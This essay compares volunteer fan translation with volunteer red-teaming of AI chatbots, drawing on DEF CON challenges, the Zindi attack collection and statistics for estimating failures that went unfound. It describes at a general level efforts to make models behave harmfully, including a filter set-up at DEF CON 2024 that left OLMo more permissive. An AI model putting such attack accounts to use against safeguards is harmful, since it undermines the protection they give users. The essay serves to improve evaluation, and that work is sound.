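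Fan groups also give members different levels of access. At YYeTs, a newcomer was labelled a trainee in the chatroom, while other members had labels such as leader or administrator. But a fan group's entry test comes before any real work, whereas the online pilot was itself a test of AI systems. The 427 people who finished outside the top 30 still had a chance to find failures, and the organisers could keep any they found. An open first round therefore wastes much less effort than an exam. Organisers can also keep unreleased systems away from strangers by using a public product in the open round and reserving the unreleased ones for people with a record of careful work.

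Its effect on diversity depends on how the organiser chooses who advances. The pilot asked participants to produce as many failures as possible, and a ranking based on that goal may favour someone who finds twenty versions of a common failure over someone who finds one that nobody else noticed. Kennedy and colleagues report that the in-person team had a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but they give no breakdown and don't compare the team with the 457 people it came from. They also don't report whether high scorers in the pilot, who worked on meal plans and film spoilers, were better than other participants at testing office software.

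Organisers could reduce the problem by choosing the best few testers in each language or area of experience instead of the best 30 overall. IMDA did something similar by awarding one of its prizes to the top tester from each country in the regional-language half. Organisers could also give extra points for failures that few other people find, so that unusual knowledge counts for more.

Graded access can't help people who never enter the first round. Singh and colleagues list several obvious barriers to a public exercise, including registration fees, poor internet access and not hearing about it. An event open to every adult in a country may still attract mainly people who already follow AI. Scanlation groups deal with this by advertising on the comic itself, where the series' readers will see the notice. A chatbot's developer could similarly invite testers inside the product, so that people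 who use it in Khmer see the invitation in Khmer.

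## Checking the quality of volunteer work

Fan groups keep checking recruits' work after probation. They review each episode to see whether the subtitles follow the group's format, are faithful to the source, and please the audience.

A subtitle can fit the screen, appear on time and sound natural but still be a wrong translation. Suppose a character says "I never said she took the money" and the subtitle means "I said she never took the money". A viewer who knows no English will probably enjoy the scene despite the error.

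Format is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone who has the rules can do it, and often a simple program can too. Checking fidelity takes someone who knows both languages and has the original. Only the viewers can say whether they are pleased, and a group that gets no complaints has learned little about its accuracy.

### Style guides

Transcribers at The Burrow, the Spanish-to-Chinese group, had to follow the same typographical conventions so that other members could understand the text and fit it to the video. *Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese* reports that applicants practised the technical and writing rules as part of the entry test. Editors presumably spent less time teaching these rules afterwards.

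A program can check the gaps between subtitles in seconds, and gaps that are too short can affect how people watch. One professional code recommends at least four frames, which is 160 milliseconds at 25 frames a second, so that the eye notices the change. *A reception study on non-professional subtitling* (Orrego-Carmona, 2016) compared a DVD's subtitles with two volunteer versions. The DVD's gaps were never shorter than 160 milliseconds, but for one clip, half the gaps in one of the volunteer files were 20 milliseconds or less. Viewers tended to read straight on to the next line without looking back at the picture.

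No style guide can settle whether a joke has survived translation, so The Burrow still needed people to read the result.

### Correctors, editors and "capture worms"

The Burrow's correctors checked the Spanish transcript early on, which mattered because the translators worked from it. If a transcriber mishears a word and the corrector misses it, everyone afterwards will take the wrong word for real dialogue. An editor who compares the Chinese with the written Spanish will find that they match, and has to listen to the episode to discover the mistake.

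The group also had a scheme called "capture worms" for errors that other subgroups or fans noticed. Whoever found an error gained points, and whoever had made it lost some. Each month, the director added these points to those for finished tasks and meeting attendance, and showed everyone's total at an online meeting. At the end of the year, the member and the subgroup with the most points received gifts, access to more material or higher status. Members also compiled lists of errors to learn from.

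This gives people a reason to do a tedious job and to criticise their friends' work. But it counts the errors people find, which may not be the ones that matter. Unless a serious mistranslation earns more points than a misplaced comma, members who want points have more reason to look for small errors, which are easier to find. The penalty could also discourage people from taking on difficult episodes, where they are bound to make more mistakes, and it gives translators a good reason not to report their own errors after release. The points for finished tasks may offset some of this. The researchers described the scheme but didn't measure whether errors became less common.

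### An experiment with viewers

Orrego-Carmona tested whether viewers understand less when volunteers write the subtitles. The participants were 52 students at a university in Tarragona, Spain, half with a low level of English and half with a high level. They watched three clips of about three minutes each from the American comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. One set of subtitles came from the Spanish DVD. The others came from two volunteer communities, aRGENTeaM, which writes in Latin American Spanish, and TusSeries.com, which writes in the Spanish of Spain.

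Each student saw every clip and every set of subtitles once. Orrego-Carmona varied which subtitles went with which clip, so that a difficult clip wouldn't count against only one set. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. After each clip, they answered seven questions about its content and rated how well they had understood it and how easy the translation was to follow. They knew the research was about translated products, but not that it was about subtitles.

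The main hypothesis was that students would understand more with the professional subtitles. Orrego-Carmona divided it into seven narrower ones:

| Hypothesis | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional subtitles lead to more correct answers | Average out of 7: DVD 5.91, aRGENTeaM 5.96, TusSeries 5.37 | Only against TusSeries |
| They take less effort to read | No overall difference in the students' ratings | No |
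| Viewers feel they understand more | No overall difference in the students' ratings | No |
| They leave more attention for the picture | The picture got a similar share of attention with all three | No |
| The eye rests on each point for less time | Average on the subtitles: DVD 178 milliseconds, aRGENTeaM 197, TusSeries 202 | Yes |
| Viewers skip fewer of them | No significant difference | No |
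| Switching between picture and text depends on the subtitles | Switches per subtitle: DVD 2.01, aRGENTeaM 1.88, TusSeries 1.81 | Yes |

The main hypothesis therefore failed. The professional subtitles did do better on eye tracking, since longer pauses usually mean a text is harder to read, and a viewer who looks down to read and then back up would be expected to switch about twice per subtitle. But the DVD's lettering was also slightly larger and less bright, which may explain some of the difference in pauses.

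Students who read the TusSeries subtitles answered 82.6% of the questions about the dialogue correctly, compared with 94.8% for the DVD and 93.6% for aRGENTeaM. Orrego-Carmona suspects that the TusSeries subtitles were not as good. The regional variety of Spanish doesn't explain the gap, because the DVD was also made for Spain.

Yet the students' opinions did not consistently reflect the problem. In the second clip, they felt they had understood less with TusSeries than with the DVD. In the third, they rated their understanding higher with TusSeries than with aRGENTeaM, and they found TusSeries easier to follow than the DVD. A group that relied on such ratings could easily have missed the weaker subtitles.

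The experiment is good evidence that some volunteers can match professionals, but it can't show how many do. It covered nine minutes of one comedy, and Orrego-Carmona chose the two communities because they try to imitate professional subtitles. A student could also answer all seven questions correctly after reading several mistranslated lines, because the questions didn't cover every line.

### What satisfied viewers can't tell

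Viewers who don't know the source language can notice some mistakes, such as a line that makes no sense or contradicts the previous scene, but not a mistranslation that is plausible in context. Fluent writing leaves fewer of these clues, so it can make inaccurate subtitles harder to catch.

Gao and Shen found a similar pattern in their Chinese survey. They asked respondents whether fansubs were better than other translations they had come across. People outside the language professions gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.5 from language students and professionals, who were presumably better able to check the translations.

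Some viewers also don't regard fidelity as essential. In the survey, 43.1% agreed that a fansub could be a good translation even if it was sometimes unfaithful. Chinese fansubbers are known for *shén fān yì*, or "zinger translations", which stray from the original to get a laugh. Viewers may therefore rate a fansub highly because it departs from the source, so a group can't use ratings to count the departures.

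Bilingual viewers can check subtitles, and some of the errors in The Burrow's scheme came from fans. But these viewers need subtitles least and may not read them closely. A group could better estimate its error rate by asking a few of them to compare a random sample of lines with the soundtrack. Public voting sites for AI models have a similar weakness when visitors vote on answers they can't check.

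### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an episode contains 100 errors and each reviewer catches 70% of the remaining errors. The first reviewer would leave 30, the second 9, and a third about 3.

Now suppose that none of the reviewers can spot 20 of the errors, perhaps because nobody in the group knows a particular slang expression. Each reviewer still catches 70% of the other 80. Two reviewers reduce those 80 to about 7, but the 20 remain, so the episode goes out with about 27 errors.

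| Reviewers | Errors left if all are visible | Errors left if 20 are invisible to the usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 44 |
| Two | 9 | 27 |
| Three | 3 | 22 |
| Two, then someone who can see every error | 3 | 8 |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind would bring the total closer to 20 but never below it. The third reviewer in the last row differs from the others only in knowing the slang, and also catches 70% of the errors they can see.

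The reviewers can't tell from their own results whether some errors are invisible to all of them. They find 70, 21 and about 6 errors if all the errors are visible, and 56, 17 and 5 if 20 are invisible. In both cases, each reviewer after the first finds 30% as many errors as the previous one, so the group will naturally conclude that the file is nearly clean.

Real reviewers don't work this predictably. They sometimes "correct" a line that was right, and they may read less carefully if they know another reviewer will follow. Errors do become invisible in practice. The Spanish scanlation group's proofreaders, for example, couldn't see mistakes that were already in the English version.

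### Counting successes at DEF CON in 2023

Organisers of AI tests also have to decide what volunteers have actually found. The best-known early attempt was the Generative Red Team Challenge at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, one of the events that Singh and colleagues observed. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, people had 50 minutes at a laptop to try as many of 21 challenges as they could on models from eight companies. A panel of independent judges reviewed each submission that was accepted as successful and awarded points.

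The organisers' slides, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the organisers accepted 2,702.

That is 42.3% of the submissions, but the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%. That rate would require about 5,953 submissions, 431 fewer than reported. The organisers may have left out ungraded submissions or averaged the rates for the 21 challenges, but these are guesses because the slides don't explain the figure. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, although their totals give 7.8. They describe the figures as initial data, and 42.3% is the safer rate to use because anyone can recalculate it from the counts.

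Journalists' accounts differ too. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives a success rate of 15.5%, which is correct as a share of all conversations, including unsubmitted ones. ITPro Today describes the 2,702 accepted submissions as if they were all the submissions. None of these rates shows how often the chatbots failed in ordinary use, since the participants were trying to make them fail and chose which conversations to submit.

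The acceptance rate also varied widely by challenge. ITPro Today reports that 76% of submissions succeeded when the task was to make a chatbot get its maths wrong, compared with 20% when it was to make one excuse human rights violations. The chatbots of 2023 may have been worse at arithmetic than at ethics, but a wrong sum is also much easier to prove, so the grading could explain some of the difference. The organisers could have checked this by mixing in conversations that experts had already judged and seeing how often the graders agreed with the experts.

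A trial at Howard University in July 2023 had already shown how much work grading takes. In the *Generative Red Team Recap* from AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, an organiser recalls that one grader could keep up with about five participants. At that ratio, the 156 laptops at DEF CON would have needed about 31 graders at a time. One person could do the first sorting, but final grades needed more than one person. The organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions.

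Those submissions are like the invisible errors in the example above, and extra graders with the same background as the organiser would not have helped. *STAR* (2024) describes a better arrangement. Its 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 dialogues with a chatbot, and if a red-teamer had tried to make the chatbot break a rule about a particular demographic group, members of that group judged the dialogue. An arbitrator could then read the dialogue along with two judges' written reasons. These reasons can help the arbitrator notice something they would have missed, although they may also carry over a judge's mistake. Judges often differ, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) found little agreement on whether attacks had succeeded.

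### A higher standard of evidence in 2024

A subtitle is the same every time someone watches it, but a chatbot may answer a question well nine times and badly the tenth. A single bad answer proves that the failure can happen, but not whether it happens once in ten attempts or once in a million.

Participants in the 2023 event looked for what AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* calls "single examples of the model behaving poorly". In 2024, AI Village asked for proper evaluations instead. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the new event as "less flashy and more procedural".

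McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe how it worked. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. That is 0.4 reports per person, compared with 2.8 submissions per person in 2023. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A panel judged each report by three criteria:

- **Significance:** the problem had to be important.
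- **Evidence:** the data had to support the claim.
- **Consistency:** the behaviour had to conflict with the model's documentation.

The last criterion gave the panel something to compare the reports with, as an editor compares a subtitle with the original dialogue. The institute had written new documentation for OLMo that stated the model's purpose and how well it should perform. McGregor and colleagues point out that without such a statement, nobody can show that a system has departed from its intended behaviour.

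AI Village asked participants to explain, as evidence, how they had chosen their examples, what they had done to them and how many they had. It also warned that a report contradicting an existing test of OLMo would need stronger evidence. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't submit ten failures and hide ninety successes. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

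Full review took a lot of effort, so the panel gave it only to reports that had passed some quicker checks. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had produced one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

The strict standard nearly drove away one of the best participants, a security engineer who kept submitting single examples and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples alongside the $500 award for systematic failures. This kept him going, but it also brought in many examples that were easy to mass-produce. At the end of the day, the panel stopped paying $50 for the most common type, which annoyed him again. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to build a case for a systematic failure, and he finished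 with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that organisers should recognise single examples but limit how many they reward. This seems sensible, but the main evidence is one man's experience, and several of the authors worked for the organisations that ran the review.

The review also found a mistake in the event's set-up. The organisers had connected OLMo to a separate filter that was supposed to stop harmful answers. When the filter detected a problem, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. This made the system more permissive than the panel had expected, and many reports reflected the flaw directly or indirectly. As with a misheard transcript at The Burrow, people could work carefully from the mistake without noticing it. Organisers should therefore check the set-up before the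 volunteers arrive.

### Tests built by a crowd

Some volunteers contribute material for a permanent test instead of reporting faults in a single product. Mistakes in that material last longer because developers may run the test on many later models.

The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, held in March and April 2026 on the competition platform Zindi, shows how much checking such a collection can involve. As meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*, explains, 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks, meaning prompts intended to make a model behave harmfully. The submissions went through several checks:

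1. Entries had to have the right structure, a supported language and complete information.
2. Software looked for attacks that repeated one another or copied the sample template, even if the wording or language was different.
3. AI models scored each attack on a 20-point scale that covered its validity, the evidence of failure, the accuracy of its labels and whether it was trivial.
4. The attack had to produce the same harmful behaviour reliably in controlled conditions.

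The final collection has 4,216 attacks, about 10% of the original number, and covers 18 African languages. Some of the other 90% were repeats rather than bad attacks, because many participants had uploaded several revisions of the same work and different people had independently thought of the same attack.

Zindi handled that last problem well. It kept duplicates by different participants out of the collection but still gave each person credit on the leaderboard for an attack they had thought of themselves. Only the strongest submission from each person or team counted towards their rank, so there was no benefit in uploading more files. Quality made up 55% of the score and variety 20%.

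The test for repeatability is a clear improvement on the single examples of 2023. It shows that the model does give the answer, but not that the answer is harmful. The organisers relied on AI judges to assess harm, and meganomaly mentions no stage at which speakers of the languages read the attacks. If the judges all misunderstood the same idiom, none of the listed checks would catch the mistake.

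A small audit could estimate how common such mistakes are. Suppose speakers of the relevant languages read 200 randomly chosen attacks and find that 20 (10%) are wrong. The organisers could then expect about 420 wrong items in the whole collection, though the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6% to 14%. They wouldn't know which other items were wrong without reading the rest, but users could stop treating a two-point difference between models as meaningful.

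### Carrying the checks over

Style guides transfer best to red-teaming, because translators and red-teamers both need to know what finished work looks like. Many participants in the 2024 event struggled to understand what counted as an acceptable report, and the panel ended up acting as something like a help desk. McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template and a public list of successful reports, perhaps with some unsuccessful ones. Giving volunteers the rules beforehand, as The Burrow did, takes less work than explaining them to each person at the event.

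Review by several people also carries over to AI evaluation, as long as the reviewers know different things. For a medical chatbot, an organiser with money for two reviewers should probably choose a doctor and someone who resembles the patients rather than two doctors, because a doctor may not notice that an answer is confusing and the other reviewer may miss a wrong dose.

Only the rewards in the "capture worms" scheme look suitable. Paying people to find errors in a published collection of tests would give them a reason to keep checking it. Penalties are riskier, because a volunteer who sees a rare failure once and can't reproduce it should still report it, but probably won't if they could lose points for a rejected report. McGregor and colleagues would exclude people whose arguments don't match their data, and would give some weight to a person's record of earlier reports. It would be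 fairer to penalise only careless or dishonest evidence, not honest reports that turn out to be wrong. Organisers would also need to let volunteers appeal, for example through a staff review like the one Gray Swan offers in its red-teaming competitions.

Of the quality checks used in fan translation, audience reaction transfers worst to red-teaming. A developer may be delighted with a report of few problems, but can't tell from reading it whether the volunteers missed any. One remedy is to plant known faults in the system beforehand and count how many the volunteers find. If they find 14 of 20, the developer has a rough idea of how many real faults they may have missed, provided the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

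## What a volunteer search covers and what it misses

Translators can count the lines they have left, but red-teamers have no list of the failures still to be found. This means they can't work out their coverage, or how much of the space of possible failures they have examined. If the volunteers run out of ideas after a day, their report will look much like a report on a system with few faults.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a similar warning by Wood and Duggan, who insist that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities.

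The search may never end. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered flaws in ordinary software is essentially unlimited. The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing which implies that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it is secure. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular program has endless flaws. But Spring's conclusion is at least as plausible for chatbots as for other software, because chatbots accept almost any text.

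Spring also points out that a flaw is a breach of somebody's policy, and policies differ and change. A chatbot that discusses drug doses may work properly in a hospital but fail badly in a homework app. The list of failures can therefore grow even if the system stays the same.

### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose a failure has probability *p* of appearing on each attempt. One attempt misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others, *n* attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

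| How often the failure appears | Missed by 100 attempts | Missed by 300 attempts | Missed by 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 74% |

The same formula limits how common an unseen failure could be. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the organiser can solve for the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time. That value, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound, is almost exactly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates it quickly.

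A failure rate below the 1% bound can still produce many failures on a large service. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would probably not appear in any of the 300 attempts, but it would occur about 100 times a day on a service with 100,000 daily conversations.

Rare failures are also a problem when there are many of them. Suppose a system has 100 failures, each appearing once in 10,000 attempts. Together they affect about 1% of attempts. A search of 300 attempts would find about three of them. After the developer fixed those three, the other 97 would still affect about 0.97% of attempts.

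### Why volunteers' attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that the 300 attempts are independent, but volunteers' attempts rarely are. One person tries an idea, changes a few words and tries it again. People nearby hear what worked and copy it. Everyone has had the same briefing, and a scoreboard or prize can draw them towards the same easy points.

In the extreme case, 30 people each make ten attempts so alike that all ten succeed or fail together. The log then has 300 lines but only 30 independent attempts, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Real volunteers will fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

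If nobody in the group would ever trigger a failure, for example because it appears only in a language none of them writes, *p* is zero and more attempts by the group won't find it. The 1% bound therefore applies only to attempts like the volunteers' own, and ordinary users may use the system quite differently.

Organisers can reduce the problem by asking people to work alone before they compare notes, and by recording failed attempts as well as successful ones. They can then at least see how many different things people tried.

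An organiser who checks the bound every hour and stops at the first good figure is more likely to stop on a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a solution in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. After each test, their method updates an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the guarantee holds whenever the developer chooses to stop. On records of real sessions with AI coding agents, their method gave tighter bounds than an older one that they had adjusted for repeated checking.

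Their mathematics also shows how risk can fall even if the list of flaws is endless. Under their assumptions, the chance of meeting an unseen failure can only go down as testing continues, and it eventually approaches zero because the remaining failures are increasingly rare. But there is no general limit on how long this takes. If the risk is spread thinly over enough different failures, a long test may hardly reduce it.

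The method also needs test inputs drawn independently from the tasks that people will bring to the system. Li and colleagues extend it to a different mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how that mix differs from real use. Volunteers who type whatever occurs to them don't meet either condition. An organiser could give some of them randomly chosen tasks from real use, which would make the statistics more trustworthy but waste much of the volunteers' inventiveness. This would also do little to protect against criminals, who will look for rare failures on purpose.

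### Estimating what nobody has found

Planting known faults is one way to learn how much a search has missed. Another is to have two teams search the same system separately and see how much their findings overlap. Ecologists count animals this way. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), researchers first applied the method to software inspections in 1992.

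Suppose the first team finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, of which 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60 flaws, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws in the system, its 50 must be a third of the total:

Estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

Together, the teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different flaws, so about 60 remain unfound. The flaws the first team found serve the same purpose as planted faults, with the advantage of being real.

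The figure is rough even in ideal conditions, because the overlap depends partly on luck. With these numbers, the true total could plausibly be from about 110 to 190. If the overlap were only three or four flaws, the estimate would be nearly useless.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for estimating a total by comparing two lists. The lists must be independent, and it must be possible to tell when the same case is on both. Every case must have the same chance of getting onto a list, and the total must not change in the meantime. All four conditions are hard to meet in AI testing.

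Keeping the total number of flaws fixed is mostly a matter of organisation. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for computer security in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws unfixed, so that a second team can find them again. If a developer repaired the first team's 60 flaws before the second team searched, the two sets of findings could not overlap. AI developers could keep an unchanged copy of the model for the second team and repair the public one. An unchanged copy doesn't settle Spring's objection, though. If the supply of flaws is unlimited, 150 can only be an estimate of the flaws that teams like these could find.

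Matching flaws is harder, because two volunteers may get the same bad medical advice with very different questions, and the organiser has to decide whether that is one flaw or two. Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, a laboratory error can create a "ghost", an apparent animal that nobody catches again, and ghosts make the population look larger than it is. If the organiser failed to recognise five of the 20 shared flaws, the overlap would fall to 15 and the estimated total would rise to 200.

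### When two teams think alike

Shared habits make the estimate too low. Suppose the system has another 500 flaws that appear only in languages neither team speaks. The teams would still find 60 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common, and the calculation would still give 150, because neither list would contain any evidence of the other 500.

Teams don't have to be completely blind to a flaw for this to happen. Suppose a system has 100 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 50% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Each team would find about 50 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. About 25 of the easy flaws, and almost none of the hard ones, would be found by both teams. The estimate would be about 141, less than half the true total of 300, even if the teams worked independently. The easy flaws increase the overlap, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

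People who count hidden populations know this problem. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* describes two counts in Cambodia that used outreach workers. The organisers told them to search beyond their usual places, but the workers probably still favoured familiar spots, and similar ones in both counts. Red-teamers who have read the same articles about chatbot failures will presumably do much the same.

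*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that the method also underestimates the faults remaining after a software inspection, because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. The paper proposes a correction based on past experience, which a new volunteer programme wouldn't have. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Red-teamers are unlikely to do better, because they don't have a finished document to work through as inspectors do.

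More teams would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other. With many volunteers, an organiser can also use versions of the method that relax some of its assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes iSENSE, a tool that treats successive batches of a crowd's bug reports as separate captures and predicts the total number of bugs. Some of the formulas it draws on allow for bugs that are harder to find, and others for workers who differ in skill, but none can count flaws that the whole crowd would miss.

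An organiser who has matched the flaws carefully should therefore treat the estimate of 60 unfound flaws as closer to a minimum than a best guess. A large estimate is still a good reason to keep looking, though a small one would be a much weaker reason to stop.

### Duplicated work as waste and as evidence

Many fan translators try to prevent overlap. The Spanish-language scanlation group that Valero Porras and Cassany studied follows a rule against "stealing" projects, so it doesn't translate a manga another group is already working on. The rule can prevent quarrels, but its practical benefit is saving labour. A second translation of a chapter takes as long as the first, and readers would usually prefer a chapter of something new.

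Chinese fansubbers duplicate each other's work much more. Wu reports that groups race to release the same popular American series, because most viewers download whichever version appears first. Only Ragbear subtitled the BBC's *Sherlock* when it came out, but once the series became a hit in China, every group made its own version. Most of that extra work added little for viewers, who needed only one set of subtitles. The extra versions could have helped to find mistakes, since a line that two groups translate in conflicting ways is worth rechecking.

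Overlap is much more valuable in red-teaming. Teams would cover more ground for the same effort if organisers gave each one a separate area to search. But if one team tested only in English and the other only in Khmer, they might find only two flaws in common instead of 20, and the formula would give a total of 1,500. If they found none in common, it would give no answer. A small overlap between teams assigned to separate areas doesn't show that many flaws remain.

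A reasonable compromise is to divide most of the search between teams but assign a randomly chosen part to two teams, without telling them which part they share. This takes extra work, but if each team finds most of what the other finds in the shared part, the organiser can be somewhat more confident in the results from areas that only one team searched.

It also helps to look at how often volunteers report the same defect. Many one-off reports are a sign that people are still discovering new defects, but if almost every report repeats an old one, new discoveries have become rare. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the risk from new defects by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 200 reports include 30 such defects, the estimate is 30 ÷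 200, or 15%. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea behind this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

The figure that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe as a conservative upper bound is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true figure was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%.

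The 15% is the chance that the next *report* will describe a new defect, because every user in that simulation meets exactly one defect. If the 200 reports came from 10,000 sessions, most of them trouble-free, the chance that the next session will run into a new defect is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. Organisers can't use red-teamers' reports to work out how often ordinary users will meet a new failure, but they can use them to help decide whether to keep the same crowd on for another day.

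All this depends on keeping the duplicates. A list with one entry per flaw makes it look as if only one person found each flaw. Organisers who remove repeats from a published collection, as Zindi did in its African challenge, should first record how many people found each flaw independently, excluding anyone who copied another person's submission.

### How instructions direct the search

Where volunteers look depends partly on their own habits and partly on the organiser's instructions. Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways in which such instructions vary, then ran an experiment to see how much the differences matter.

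The researchers took instructions from five real exercises with human testers. An AI model wrote nine versions of each, aimed at eliciting three types of harm (to people's autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, for instance, the three levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life by one particular means. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each set and used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks. The researchers removed faulty responses, which left 20,812 to analyse, and an automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded.

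| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The effect of more specific instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For autonomy and physical harm, the success rate fell as instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Specific instructions help an attacker focus, but they can also direct the attacker toward behavior the model has strong safeguards against. Short instructions succeeded more often than long ones once the researchers controlled for other differences.

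The evidence is strongest for detail, because the researchers deliberately varied it and only observed the other three features. Examples and definitions came with the original five instructions, so other differences between those five and the rest could explain part of the gap. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker, and when they used one as the target.

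Feffer and colleagues conclude that what a volunteer search covers depends on how organisers design it. Asking volunteers to look for a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for testing a different model. An organiser who asks only about physical harm and receives few successful attacks has learned little about psychological harm. The researchers therefore want organisers to publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe the instructions if the exact wording could help someone misuse the system.

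That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment didn't measure coverage directly. An attacker could raise the attack success rate by exploiting one weakness repeatedly. Worked examples might encourage this by giving the attacker something to imitate, so that it succeeds more often but finds fewer kinds of weakness.

All the attackers were also AI models, so any effect on human volunteers is an inference. The effects of examples and of telling attackers where to look seem more likely to carry over, since people also imitate examples and tend to look where they are told. The result for definitions is more doubtful. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal, which is specific to AI models. Participants at DEF CON in 2024 struggled because they didn't know what counted as an acceptable report, so it would be a mistake to remove definitions from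 volunteers' instructions on the basis of this experiment.

### Who chooses what to test

When instructions leave the choice open, volunteers follow their own tastes, and fan translation shows how uneven the resulting coverage can be. According to Wu, a translator at Ragbear who liked the lead actor in the American series *Justified* got a group leader to take it on despite very little demand. When other groups began translating lecture courses from Yale, many viewers asked Ragbear to do the same, but the main group leader refused because she thought nobody would watch a course from beginning to end.

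Volunteers may also avoid a subject because they dislike it. Several Ragbear members were unwilling to translate an episode of the medical drama *House* that criticised China's one-child policy. In the Spanish scanlation group, any member can propose a new manga and the members vote on it, which gives more people a say but still favours what most of them enjoy.

Gaps in fan translation are mostly harmless because people who want a series can see that nobody has subtitled it, and they can ask for it or join a group and translate it. A gap in red-teaming is much harder to notice. If nobody tests a chatbot's advice on disability benefits, the people who rely on that advice won't know it is untested, and the developer may assume that a large crowd would have found any problem.

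Assigning subjects to volunteers can correct much of this. Suppose volunteers make 1,000 attempts on a public chatbot and find no failures. The table compares what the organiser would know if volunteers chose their own subjects with what the organiser would know if the attempts were divided equally among subjects. It uses the earlier formula, which assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Subject | Attempts if volunteers choose | 95% upper bound | Attempts if assigned | 95% upper bound |
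|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive jokes | 700 | 0.4% | 250 | 1.2% |
| Medical advice | 250 | 1.2% | 250 | 1.2% |
| Debt advice | 45 | 6.4% | 250 | 1.2% |
| Disability benefits | 5 | 45% | 250 | 1.2% |

Both searches make 1,000 attempts without a failure, but after the first, the chatbot could still be wrong about disability benefits almost half the time. Organisers should give more attempts to subjects where a failure would do serious harm, even if that makes the division unequal, but no subject should get only five.

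Assignment has drawbacks too. Someone who knows and cares about medicine will probably find more in an hour of medical questions than in an hour of debt advice, and people may leave if they get only dull subjects. The organiser also writes the list of areas, so a subject the organiser forgot would get no attempts. It therefore makes sense to assign part of each volunteer's time and leave the rest free. Volunteers could also propose new areas, much as the Spanish scanlators propose new titles, but the organiser shouldn't put the proposals to a vote, because the popular subjects would probably win again.

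## Settling disputes

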